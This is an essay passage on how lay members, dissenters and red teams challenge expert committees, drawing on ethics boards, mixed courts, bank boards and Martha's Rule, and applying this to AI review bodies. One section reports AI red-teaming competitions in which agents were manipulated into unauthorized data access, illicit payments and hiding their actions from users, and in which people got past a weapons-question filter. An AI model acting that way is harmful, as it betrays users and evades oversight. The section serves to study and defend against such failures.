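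That greater role was probably still small. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues analysed meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed a great deal and other members little. They suggested that boards, which average 15 or more members in some surveys, could be smaller without reviewing any worse. That may be true of the specialists, but a board that cut its quietest members would probably lose its lay members first. Counting who speaks also doesn't show whether a rare question was good. None of these studies checked whether lay members' concerns were right, so they can't show how often those concerns identified real problems, or how many of those problems the experts would have missed.

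When unaffiliated members were assigned reviewers, they talked more than other members about confidentiality, and when they were not, they talked more about what the consent form disclosed. Yet in a survey that Klitzman describes, unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses to call confidentiality very important. Perhaps they raise it in meetings because it is one of the few parts of a medical study that someone without medical training can assess.

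Some lay members had asked harder questions and given up. In 2000, Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed 32 lay members of 11 boards. Relias Media's *IRBs’ lay members want more education, respect* describes one of them, who counted as a non-scientist but had a background in research. He asked whether two bad reactions to a drug might have occurred because patients had not taken it as instructed. He said the others looked at him as if he had "just landed from Krypton" and the conversation went on. The board does not seem to have found out whether his question pointed to a real problem.

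Of the 32 members, 94 per cent described their experience with the scientists as positive, but 88 per cent had occasionally felt intimidated or disrespected. Most were highly educated, with 72 per cent holding graduate or professional degrees. The true figures could be worse, because Sengupta and Lo had approached more than 20 boards, and those that treat lay members badly may have been less willing to take part.

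Nobody had told many of these members what their job was. Klitzman interviewed 46 people from 34 institutions, mostly chairs and administrators and only one non-scientific member, and found them confused about whether lay members represented anyone. One board trusted an American Indian member's advice on research among Indian communities, but later discovered that the member knew little about it. The chair of another board was pleased that clergymen on it had praised its studies in church and helped to recruit participants, although this gave them a stake in the studies they were supposed to judge.

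### The drift to consent forms

Lay members without a clear role tend to end up editing documents. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* (Allison, Abbott and Wichman, 2008) surveyed the non-scientists on the NIH's own review boards. Nearly three-quarters of those who replied thought their primary duty was to review the consent form, which tells participants what will happen to them.

One chair told Klitzman that doctors know what the words mean, so they cannot read the form as a patient would. Lay members also notice practical things. A mother who reviews studies for the University of Utah objects when a form only tells families to call a number, without saying when anyone will answer. She had once waited on hold for hours to speak to her child's doctor. She found a real but small problem, and she did so through experience that few of the researchers would have had.

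But a lay member who only edits the consent form misses most of the board's decision, and a well-written form does not make a badly designed trial safe. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), an early report from the same recordings, found that boards gave most of their attention to reducing risks and checking the quality of the research, and less than expected to the wording of consent forms.

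Lay members can also use the consent form to question the rest of the plan. If the form tells patients that they may stop taking the drug at any time, a lay member can ask what happens to somebody who stops suddenly, and the researchers may find that the plan does not cover it. Lay members of a body reviewing an AI developer can use its notice to users in the same way. If the notice promises that the company deletes conversations after 30 days, the lay member should ask who checks that the deletion happens, rather than edit the wording.

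### Lay judges beside professional judges

Lay members of medical boards are usually outnumbered, which might explain their silence. But in the mixed courts of some European countries, lay judges can hold the majority. In Croatian criminal courts, one professional judge sat with two lay judges, or two professionals with three lay judges in the most serious cases. The criminologist Sanja Kutnjak Ivković surveyed people who worked in these courts and found that lay judges seldom asked questions and very rarely outvoted the professionals. She attributes this to status, since members of a group defer to whoever seems most competent at the task, which in a court is the person with the law degree.

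Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel (1972) estimated from German trials that lay judges changed the verdict in about 1.4 per cent of cases and the sentence in about 6 per cent. In Kalven and Zeisel's American study, juries disagreed with the judge in 22 per cent of trials. The comparison exaggerates the effect of sitting beside a professional, because German courts also tried defendants who had confessed, while most Americans who admit a crime plead guilty and never face a jury. Some of the German lay judges' agreement was probably justified, since professional judges know the law and are often right. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that lay people give up some of their own judgement when they decide alongside an expert.

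Lay members also defer because they have less information. In German criminal courts, the presiding judge has read the prosecution's file before the trial, but the lay judges usually have not. They hear the evidence for the first time, when the presiding judge already has a view of it.

### What bank boards add

Banks' bad decisions show up as losses, whereas medical boards and courts rarely learn which of their decisions were wrong. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum (2009) collected data on the education and careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. Board members at state-owned banks, many of them politicians, had much less financial experience than those at private banks. Banks whose boards were less competent in finance lost more in the crisis that began in 2007.

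Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The researchers checked whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve anything, but this did not explain the result.

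Both findings can be true, because a director can understand a risk and still choose to take it. Suppose a bank can buy securities that will probably earn a little extra every year but have a one-in-twenty chance of ruining it. A director who does not understand them may approve the purchase because the credit rating is high. Expertise protects the bank from that mistake, but a director who understands the securities perfectly may also approve, because the shareholders keep the gains while creditors and taxpayers bear much of the loss if the bank fails.

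The studies also differ in that the German boards ranged from people with almost no knowledge of finance to people with a good deal, whereas the American study mostly compared boards with some expertise to boards with more. Other differences between the banks may explain part of both results. The German state-owned banks, for example, had borrowed heavily and cheaply before losing their government guarantees in 2005. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effects of a weak board from those of a weak business.

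The German study comes closest to testing lay members who hold real power over technical decisions, and its result is bad for them. The American bank cases don't support replacing experts with lay people either, because the banks' experts seem to have understood what they were approving, but their job was to serve shareholders. An AI review body needs members who can follow a safety evaluation, and it should state in writing that their duty is to the people who would be harmed. A lay member can keep asking who bears the loss, but cannot make up for a committee that does not understand the product.

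### How many, how trained and for how long

A single lay member is too few. In Relias Media's *Specialized IRB could help community-based studies*, a researcher named Gilbert argues for at least two or three, because one person has great difficulty slowing down a room of experts, while several can support each other. The National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* includes a recommendation that unaffiliated members hold at least a quarter of the seats, which would be four on a board of 15. British rules for clinical trials, introduced in 2004, required a third of each ethics committee to be lay. Half of those lay members had to be people who had never been health professionals or run clinical research, a condition that would have excluded Butcher.

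The University of Utah has gone further, with only two scientists among the ten members of its Panel C, according to AAHRPP, which accredits American research protection programmes. This suits the panel's purpose of bringing in communities that researchers often leave out. It would suit a technical safety decision less well, and a lay majority may still defer to the professionals, as in Croatia's courts. An AI review body of nine might have three lay members and six specialists, some of them new to the case and none paid by the developer.

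Most boards choose and train lay members casually. Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles*, received 76 usable replies from people who knew how their institutions recruited members. The most common method was referral by a current member, which tends to bring in people the group already likes. More than three-quarters gave lay and unaffiliated members no training beyond what other members received. Only seven of Sengupta and Lo's 32 members had had a formal orientation, which could be just an hour's conversation. One member told Klitzman they had been instructed to do what everyone else was doing.

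Panel C trains its members in stages. CARE-Q (2025), a webinar about the panel, describes individual introductions and practice reviews, followed by reviews in pairs with support from staff. Members do not get a study of their own until the fourth meeting. Nobody has reported whether this leads to better decisions, but it gives members a chance to learn the vocabulary before they have to raise objections.

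Training can also teach lay members which questions not to ask. A committee can guard against this by having new members read one real case before any training and write down everything that puzzles them. After the training, they can mark the questions that still have no answer. An AI review body could use an old release decision, preferably one that went wrong in a way the members have not heard about.

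Long service has a similar trade-off. Sengupta and Lo's members had served an average of 8.4 years, though Klitzman suspects that many others leave early because they feel unprepared or overwhelmed. *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees* notes that experienced members speed up reviews and that community representatives are the hardest to keep. Faster reviews help the committee, but a lay member who works quickly may have stopped asking for explanations.

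No study identifies the point at which a lay member becomes an insider. In the factory audits, teams reported slightly fewer violations when one of the auditors had visited even once before, but those auditors were returning to the same factory. A medical board sees different studies every month, so its lay members mostly become familiar with their colleagues and the routine. An AI review body may see the same few developers and successive versions of the same model, and its members would become familiar with those too. A three-year term without immediate renewal, with one of three lay members leaving each year, would allow roughly a year to learn and two to be useful, though these numbers are a guess. A body that records who raised which concern could later check whether its lay members raised fewer in their third year.

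### Who speaks first and what silence means

German law requires lay judges to vote before the professional judges and the presiding judge to vote last. This stops lay judges from copying the professionals' votes. It does less to limit the influence of the presiding judge, who has usually explained the case during the discussion before anyone votes.

A committee can protect the discussion by collecting questions in writing before the meeting. The chair reads out the lay members' questions first, and the developer or the specialists answer them before the primary reviewer recommends a decision. This order fits the findings of Lidz and colleagues, who saw unaffiliated members participate more when they did not have to present a study themselves. However, one board Klitzman studied avoided using doctors as primary reviewers and sometimes gave the job to community members. That could work for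 a study of a teaching method, but a lay person summarising a toxicology report will probably repeat the researchers' own summary.

The chair matters as much as the speaking order. In Relias Media's *Nurture input from community members*, a chair named Gordon admits that chairs tend to attend to whoever is loudest, while the community member "sits there quietly and gets ignored by everyone". A chair who asks "Any objections?" will hear from the confident members. Lay members can more easily admit that they want something repeated if the chair asks them by name, "Which part would you like to hear again?", because the question assumes that they do.

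Under the federal rule, a study needs approval from a majority of the members present, not just of those voting, so an abstention counts against it. If seven people attend and three vote yes, two vote no and two abstain, the study is not approved. Discussion has no similar safeguard. A lay member who says nothing may agree with the plan or may have stopped following the discussion, and the minutes won't show which.

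Japan's mixed courts, which began in 2009, partly address this problem. Three professional judges sit with six lay judges, and a majority counts only if it includes at least one judge of each kind. An AI review body could likewise require at least one lay vote in favour of a release. With three lay members, one stubborn person could not block a sound plan, but the specialists would have to explain it well enough to persuade at least one lay member. That member might still vote in favour only because they were tired of disagreeing.

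The ballot should therefore offer "I could not follow this well enough to judge" as a third answer besides yes and no. One of Klitzman's boards already postpones a study if the consent form is unclear, and gives its community members' opinions extra weight in that decision. If a lay member of an AI review body chooses the third answer, the chair should ask which part was unclear and have the developer explain it again before the committee votes.

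## Choosing the form of challenge: devil's advocates, real dissenters and red teams

A lay member can tell the committee that she could not follow an argument, but some plans need somebody to argue that they are wrong. For that, an organisation can appoint a devil's advocate, a group member who must argue against the plan whatever their own view. It can seek authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who believes what they are arguing. Or it can set up a red team, a separate group that attacks a plan or system to find its weaknesses.

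A devil's advocate needs a few hours to prepare and risks little, because everyone knows the chair assigned the role. A real dissenter has to contradict colleagues, sometimes including her own boss, and persist after they think they have answered her. Members of a red team need technical skill, time and permission to do things that would normally get them arrested, such as carrying an imitation bomb through an airport checkpoint.

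### Assigned critics

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional position in 1983, when it shortened the procedure, as psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

Management researchers later tested the idea in the laboratory. Typically, some participants read a business case with an expert's recommendation, while others also read a critique of that recommendation. Charles Schwenk pooled the results of such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people who had met a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who had not. Because the usual comparison was with uncriticised expert advice, the experiments show that an assigned critic is better than no critic, but not whether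 an assigned critic is as good as somebody who really disagrees.

Later experiments mostly agree with Schwenk. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) compared groups that had a devil's advocate, groups that had only an expert's advice, and groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. The groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than the others. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They found that groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan.

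In a student thesis, *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context*, Kasi (2018) put 148 people into groups of four for a shipwreck survival exercise. Groups with a devil's advocate gave more accurate answers but felt less cohesive, although their members trusted each other about as much. Kasi suggests using the technique in one-off meetings rather than in groups that have to go on working together. A standing review committee is one of those groups, so it should at least rotate the role, because members may come to dislike someone who always has it.

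### Why a real dissenter may work better

Nemeth doubted that faked disagreement would bring the same benefit as real disagreement. She and her students tested this in two experiments published in 2001.

In one, each participant sat at a table with three other people, separated by partitions, and communicated with them by computer. They had to agree on compensation for somebody's pain and suffering after an injury, and all of them started with a low figure. The researchers had written all the messages she received in advance. Two of the others always agreed with her. The third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When he argued for a high sum, some participants believed that he meant it, and others believed that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from what they believed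 about him.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the view they already held. Nemeth concluded that a role-played critic can strengthen the majority's first opinion because people rehearse their replies. But she reports this result as a comparison with authentic dissent, so it is weaker evidence that a devil's advocate makes people more stubborn than they would be with no critic.

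Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared sincere dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy. Groups discussed a management problem over eight rounds while the researchers' accomplice typed objections from a script. In some groups she was a sincere dissenter. In others she was a devil's advocate whose real opinion the group did not know, knew to be the opposite of what she argued, or knew to be exactly what she argued. Even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed her own case, participants later produced fewer and less creative solutions than they did after sincere dissent. Being asked to play the part seems to have been enough to make her objections less useful. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is acting because they cannot change her mind.

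The researchers in that experiment measured quality by rating the ideas that participants wrote down after the discussion, and did not test whether the groups decided correctly. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that reading an objection alone may differ from arguing about it in a group. The scripts also prevented the devil's advocate from pressing harder after a weak reply, as a good one would in a meeting. Neither experiment seems to have had a large, direct replication.

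Reviewers of this research have reached different conclusions. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the RAND Corporation, note that a devil's advocate sometimes makes people more confident in the explanation they already prefer. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a doctoral dissertation that drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, rates devil's advocacy as one of only three analytic techniques with moderate to strong support. Both may be right, since the support comes largely from studies that compare a devil's advocate with no critic, and the doubts from studies that compare one with a sincere critic. Experience in the field has not settled the matter, as none of the American intelligence agencies whose staff Artner and colleagues interviewed in 2014 was routinely measuring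 whether such techniques improved its analysis.

Nemeth accepts one substitute for a real dissenter. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, and then must answer questions about it. She considers this about as close as an organisation can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. Her argument is plausible, because several days of looking for reasons may change the writer's own mind, which ten minutes of playing a part seldom does. But it rests on one firm's practice, and we cannot tell from the firm's results what the memos contributed.

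### Disagreement that is already in the room

Group members often disagree without anyone being assigned to do so. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared the effect of this real disagreement with that of an assigned critic. Their participants were 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, so the experiment is more relevant to a working committee than most studies of students. Each participant first chose between alternatives alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which either everyone had made the same choice or one person had chosen differently from the other two. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate.

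Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already want to do. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than the devil's advocate did, apparently because it made people less confident. But the study's 201 participants formed only 67 groups, about 17 for each of the four combinations, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An organisation can combine real dissenters with a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds, to see whether they would keep putting money into a losing one. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gave a member who already had doubts an acceptable reason to keep raising them.

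Disagreement may also bring out facts that only one member of a group knows. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile. In the version that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used in 2006, groups of three chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. All three members read the same three bad points about C, but six of C's seven good points were divided among them, two to each. The other candidates' bad points were divided in the same way. Each member's information therefore made C look worse than the others, and the group could see that C was the best only by combining what its members knew.

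The researchers asked the members for their own choices before the discussion and formed groups accordingly.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 19 (100%) |

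Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for those whose members agreed, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54 per cent. In one group that agreed, the members told each other their choice, mentioned no facts about the candidates, and hired the wrong pilot.

The popular conclusion from this experiment, that a dissenter helps even when she is wrong, rests on the difference between 7 and 26 per cent. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had found the right answer, that difference would no longer have been statistically significant. When Garold Stasser and William Titus first tried the idea in 1985, groups with two opposing factions did no better than groups that agreed (12 per cent right compared with 24 per cent). The evidence that it helps to have somebody who is right is much stronger, though less surprising. But the researchers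 could not decide at random who would prefer C when given misleading facts, and those people may have been better at the task.

The bottom row of the table is the most useful for a committee. Every group with all the facts chose correctly, whereas nearly three-quarters of the groups whose members disagreed, but included no one who was right, chose wrongly. A meta-analysis of 25 years of research, which Nicholson cites, found a correlation of 0.56, large for this field, between how much of its members' unique information a group pooled and how good its decision was. A review committee can therefore gain more by circulating everybody's facts than by staging an argument about some of them. Before a meeting on an AI release, for example, each member could write down what they know about the model that the others may not.

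An assigned critic can help a group bring out information that only some members hold, if the chair gives him the right instructions. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave groups a murder mystery in which each member held different clues, and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked. According to Roberto (2012), they told the devil's advocate to question assumptions, probe people's reasoning and encourage them to think differently, rather than to defend another suspect. These groups also had more personal conflict, and Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the clues are harder to piece together. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, on contrarian teams, adds that the devil's advocate should disclose whatever he knows, even if it contradicts the apparent consensus.

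There is little support for trying to improve decisions by making meetings more argumentative. De Dreu and Weingart found that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, an updated meta-analysis of work teams, found that teams that argued more about the task performed very slightly worse on average. Its *Online Appendix* gives a correlation with performance of −0.09 for arguments about the task and −0.28 for personal friction. Poor performance may cause some of the conflict, since failing teams have more to argue about.

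Committees can also invite a sincere opponent from outside. After abolishing its devil's advocate, the Catholic Church asked the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. It heard him and decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led to closer scrutiny of the evidence, but nobody can check this. Because Hitchens had no stake in the Church and no fear of it, he could speak freely, but the Church could also easily dismiss what he said.

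### Red teams and what became of their findings

Red teams have a better reputation than devil's advocates, but the evidence for them consists mostly of individual cases. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned red teams to some of a large number of similar plans and compared the results. The cases are still informative because they differ in whether anyone could check what the red team said.

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts examine the same secret material on Soviet weapons as the agency's own analysts. The historian Richard Pipes chaired the best-known panel, called Team B. Its members were specialists, and they believed what they argued. But the organisers deliberately chose people who already considered the Soviet threat more serious than the CIA did, and set up no panel of people who considered it less serious.

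Team B concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions and forces. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235. The panel also looked for signs of a system that could detect submarines without using sound, found none, and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. An organisation that hires people to find a danger and lets them treat missing evidence as a sign of it is likely to get a warning whether or not the danger exists.

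The CIA's record was not good either. In the 1960s its analysts underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, which was one reason for the experiment. They later overestimated how fast it would modernise them. Pipes still maintained that his panel had understood Soviet intentions better than the agency had. Intentions are hard to verify even decades later. The number of bombers eventually became known, but too late for the officials who had to decide in 1976.

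Red teams get clearer results when they test airport security, because a fake bomb either gets onto the aeroplane or does not. After terrorists blew up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a red team to test airport security by trying to get past it. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that his team had succeeded up to 90 per cent of the time. He said that managers had told the team not to write up some of its findings and not to return to the airports that did worst, and had begun to warn airports before the tests.

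Dzakovic was an aggrieved witness, but investigators confirmed an important part of his account. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' complaints in the US government, reported in 2003 that they had found gross mismanagement of the red team programme and a resulting danger to the public. Better checkpoints might still not have stopped the hijackers in 2001, because the rules at the time let passengers carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, and the hijackers may have relied on that rule rather than on the weakness the red team had found.

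Publicity seems to help get a red team's findings acted on. In 2015 ABC News reported that government testers had got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the secretary of homeland security promptly reassigned the acting head of the screening agency. The testers in the 1990s had probably found something similar, but the public did not know. A red team needs to be able to report to somebody who suffers if nothing changes, and a manager whose own programme has failed the test is a poor choice.

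In July 2024 the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that all four UK governments use red teams, people brought in from outside government and the civil service to challenge the evidence, policies and advice on major emergencies. Its first report found that groupthink, the tendency of a close group to agree too readily, had often weakened the advice to ministers on preparing for a pandemic. Ministers had not heard a broad enough range of scientific opinion and had not challenged what they did hear. The UK had planned mainly for influenza and for coping with a virus rather than stopping it. In January 2025 the UK government agreed that its planning needed this kind of outside challenge.

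The inquiry did not have evidence that red teams would have prevented the mistake, and part of the problem was that the government had not acted on all the lessons it already had. In 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is also a coronavirus, and asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. They also held a large influenza exercise that year, but by the time Covid-19 arrived the government had finished acting on fewer than half of its lessons. An outside team might have asked why the national plan covered only one kind of virus, but officials might equally have failed to act on its report.

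### Who finds which failures in AI systems

The AI industry uses red teams more than almost any other. Testers try to make a model do something it should not, such as give dangerous instructions or leak private data, and the developer fixes the failures they find. Because each attempt leaves a record, researchers can count failures, which they could not do with Team B.

Andy Zou and colleagues (2025) reported on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. The agents viewed data without authorization, made illicit payments and broke rules that applied to the business they were working for. In a similar competition, Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues (2026) counted 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 leading models. An attempt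 counted as a success only if the agent also hid its actions from the user.

The yield was a little over 3 per cent in both competitions. A committee would soon stop listening to a member with that record, but a failed attempt here takes up very little of anyone's time, because software does most of the checking. It therefore makes sense to invite the public to attack a system when a machine can tell at once whether an attack has succeeded, but much less sense to invite worries that would each take an engineer half a day to investigate.

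The members of the public in these competitions chose to enter, competed for prizes and in many cases knew a good deal about AI, so they were not typical lay people. Experience with tools also matters. Rob Mulla and colleagues (2025) studied 1,674 people who attempted 30 security challenges involving language models. Only 5 per cent of them used software to automate their attempts, and the automated attempts succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for manual ones. People who could write such software were probably better at the challenges anyway, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of automation.

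Anthropic tested a filter meant to block questions about chemical and biological weapons, first on invited testers and then on the public. In early 2025 it reported that 183 invited testers had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype, and none had found a single method that worked on all ten test questions. It then opened a revised version to anyone. In about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four got through all eight levels. The filter had changed, and the public had to meet an easier standard because they could use a different method at each level, so they did not necessarily find something the invited group had missed. The result is better evidence for testing a system again after changing it than for using any particular kind of tester.

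Other kinds of failure are hard to recognise. Crystal Chang and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists to test several versions of ChatGPT on medical questions. Medically trained reviewers judged about 20 per cent of the 1,504 answers inappropriate because those answers were unsafe, revealed private information, invented facts or were biased. A lay person could have asked many of the same questions but would have found the wrong answers quite convincing. Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues (2025), describing Microsoft's tests of more than 100 AI products, likewise say that they need specialists to judge content in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

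Knowledge of a community is also expertise. In a red-teaming challenge organised by Singapore's government, with results published in 2025, 54 people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in language models, in English and in their own languages. Many were specialists in language, culture or society. An engineer or doctor who doesn't know Tamil would not notice that a model's joke in Tamil is an insult. Somebody who grew up with the language might notice without any technical training, which is the best argument for using lay testers of AI.

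No study has yet had experts and lay people spend the same number of hours testing the same version of a model, then counted the failures that only one group found. Until then, a developer can assign testers by the knowledge needed to recognise each kind of failure, such as skilled attackers for security holes that software can confirm, clinicians for medical answers, and the people a model describes for stereotypes about them.

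### A language model as the critic

Researchers have also tried using a machine as devil's advocate, because it doesn't fear a boss or mind being disliked by the group. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI system's recommendation and added a language model to play the critic. When the critic argued against the recommendation, there were signs that the groups became better at judging when to rely on the AI system. It added little to their workload, and they liked it more when it could reply to them.

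Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied groups in which one junior member faced three senior ones. Each group made some decisions with a language model arguing against the majority and others without it. Members, especially the junior ones, were more satisfied with the discussion when the model took part. But there were only 12 groups, and satisfaction doesn't measure decision quality. Better decisions may even come with less pleasant discussions, as in Kasi's experiment with human critics.

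*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a different use for the language model. A member with an unpopular opinion would tell the model privately, and the model would present the opinion to the group as its own. This might have helped an engineer such as Rodney Rocha, who kept quiet in the meeting about Columbia's damaged wing. But the group would think the model had come up with the objection, and Nemeth's evidence suggests that people take an objection less seriously when they think nobody believes it. The group also could not ask the objector about what he saw in the laboratory. In a small group, the others would probably guess who had objected.

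Language models have done better when their job was to find specific errors. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, trained one to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial on about 20,000 expert reviews of papers for a machine-learning conference. A language model pointed out vague or mistaken comments to some reviewers, and 27 per cent of those who received this feedback revised their reviews. Today's models are much more capable than the ones in these experiments, so they probably find more errors.

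This suggests giving a language model the papers before the meeting and asking it for a list of specific, checkable problems, each with a page reference. A specialist can then discard the ones that aren't real. If the committee is reviewing an AI model, the model that critiques it should come from a different developer, because models that the same company trained in the same way may share blind spots.

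### Matching the challenge to the kind of miss

The right form of challenge depends on whether an organisation tends to miss flaws because nobody notices them, because warnings have no effect or because everyone has got used to them.

A red team is the best choice when nobody has seen the flaw but a test could reveal it. The organisation should choose testers who can recognise the failure and let them attack the version it intends to use. Some flaws, such as a wrong forecast of how schools will use a tutoring system, will not show up in a test before release. In those cases, the committee should bring together people who already disagree and have different information, and make sure everyone reads all of it. A devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback if he asks for missing facts instead of defending an opposite opinion.

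If someone has already raised the flaw and been ignored, appointing a critic wastes time, because the organisation has a sincere dissenter. She should present the objection in her own name, with her own evidence, to someone who can stop the plan. If she is afraid to, a colleague who shares her view can do it. A red team would help no more than the Federal Aviation Administration's did, unless its report goes to someone above the managers who ignored her.

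Flaws that the whole group has come to accept are the hardest to challenge from inside, because no member has a private doubt to raise. Ten minutes of role-play will probably lead members to repeat why they stopped worrying. It is better for a specialist who has not worked on the plan to write a case against it, like the Finchwood memo. The specialist can start from the organisation's list of waivers and explain how the next one could end badly. If a test could show the danger, a red team can then demonstrate it, as Richard Feynman did with a clamp and a glass of iced water.

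An organisation that does not yet know which flaws it tends to miss can start with the step that takes the least effort. Before any discussion, every member writes down whether they would approve the plan and which fact worries them most. If their answers differ, those in the minority speak first. If everyone would approve the plan, one specialist spends several days writing the case against it, and the committee does not vote until it has read that memo. A red team then tests whichever of the weaknesses described in the memo it can.

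## Sending lay warnings to a second expert team

Organisations ask committee members, assigned critics and red teams to take part. Hospital patients, their families and product users often notice problems without being asked, but they can usually report them only to the people whose judgement they doubt. Since 2024, English hospitals have let patients and families call in a separate team of specialists to examine the patient.

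### Martha's Rule

In the summer of 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills fell off her bike and injured her pancreas. At King's College Hospital in London she developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and she died on 31 August. Her mother, the journalist Merope Mills, had repeatedly warned staff that Martha was getting worse, according to Blackwood (2026) in *Martha's Rule and the perioperative team*. Mills later wrote that she had told a doctor she feared Martha would go into septic shock over the bank holiday weekend.

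The hospital's own investigation identified five occasions when it would have been appropriate for staff to involve intensive care, which had a free bed, according to Wikipedia's *Martha's Rule*. In 2022 a coroner ruled that Martha would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, as BBC News reported in *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England*. Her parents had correctly warned her doctors, but they had nobody outside the ward team to take their warning to.

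They campaigned for a way round the ward team, and it now works like this:

1. Staff ask every inpatient at least once a day whether they feel better or worse, and record the answer.
2. A patient, relative or carer who thinks the patient is deteriorating tells the ward staff.
3. If they feel that nobody is responding, they ring a number that the hospital advertises on its posters, at any hour. Staff can ring it too, including junior staff who disagree with a senior colleague.
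4. Reviewers, usually from the critical care outreach team, assess the patient urgently. Outreach staff specialise in very ill patients and work across the hospital's wards.
5. The reviewers give advice, change the treatment or arrange a transfer, for example to intensive care.

The reviewers come from a different team because the ward team may be fixated on its own first diagnosis. A doctor who has dismissed a concern would also have to admit a mistake to act on it. Outreach staff look at the case fresh and can still read the chart, but they are not independent of hospital management because they work for the same hospital. Queensland's version, Ryan's Rule, sends calls to a government telephone line first, according to *Patient and family activated escalation systems*, a review by Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros (2026).

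### What the callers found

NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that the helplines received 12,301 calls from September 2024 to February 2026. Of these, 4,047 helped to identify acute deterioration, meaning that the patient was rapidly getting worse. Treatment changed in 2,310 cases, including 524 transfers that NHS England describes as potentially life-saving. Staff made 1,781 of the calls, and 1,080 of those (61 per cent) helped to identify deterioration. That leaves 10,520 calls from patients and families, of which 2,967 (about 28 per cent) did.

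NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) adds one more month and separates families from patients:

| Who called | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

The total had passed 19,000 by the end of July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

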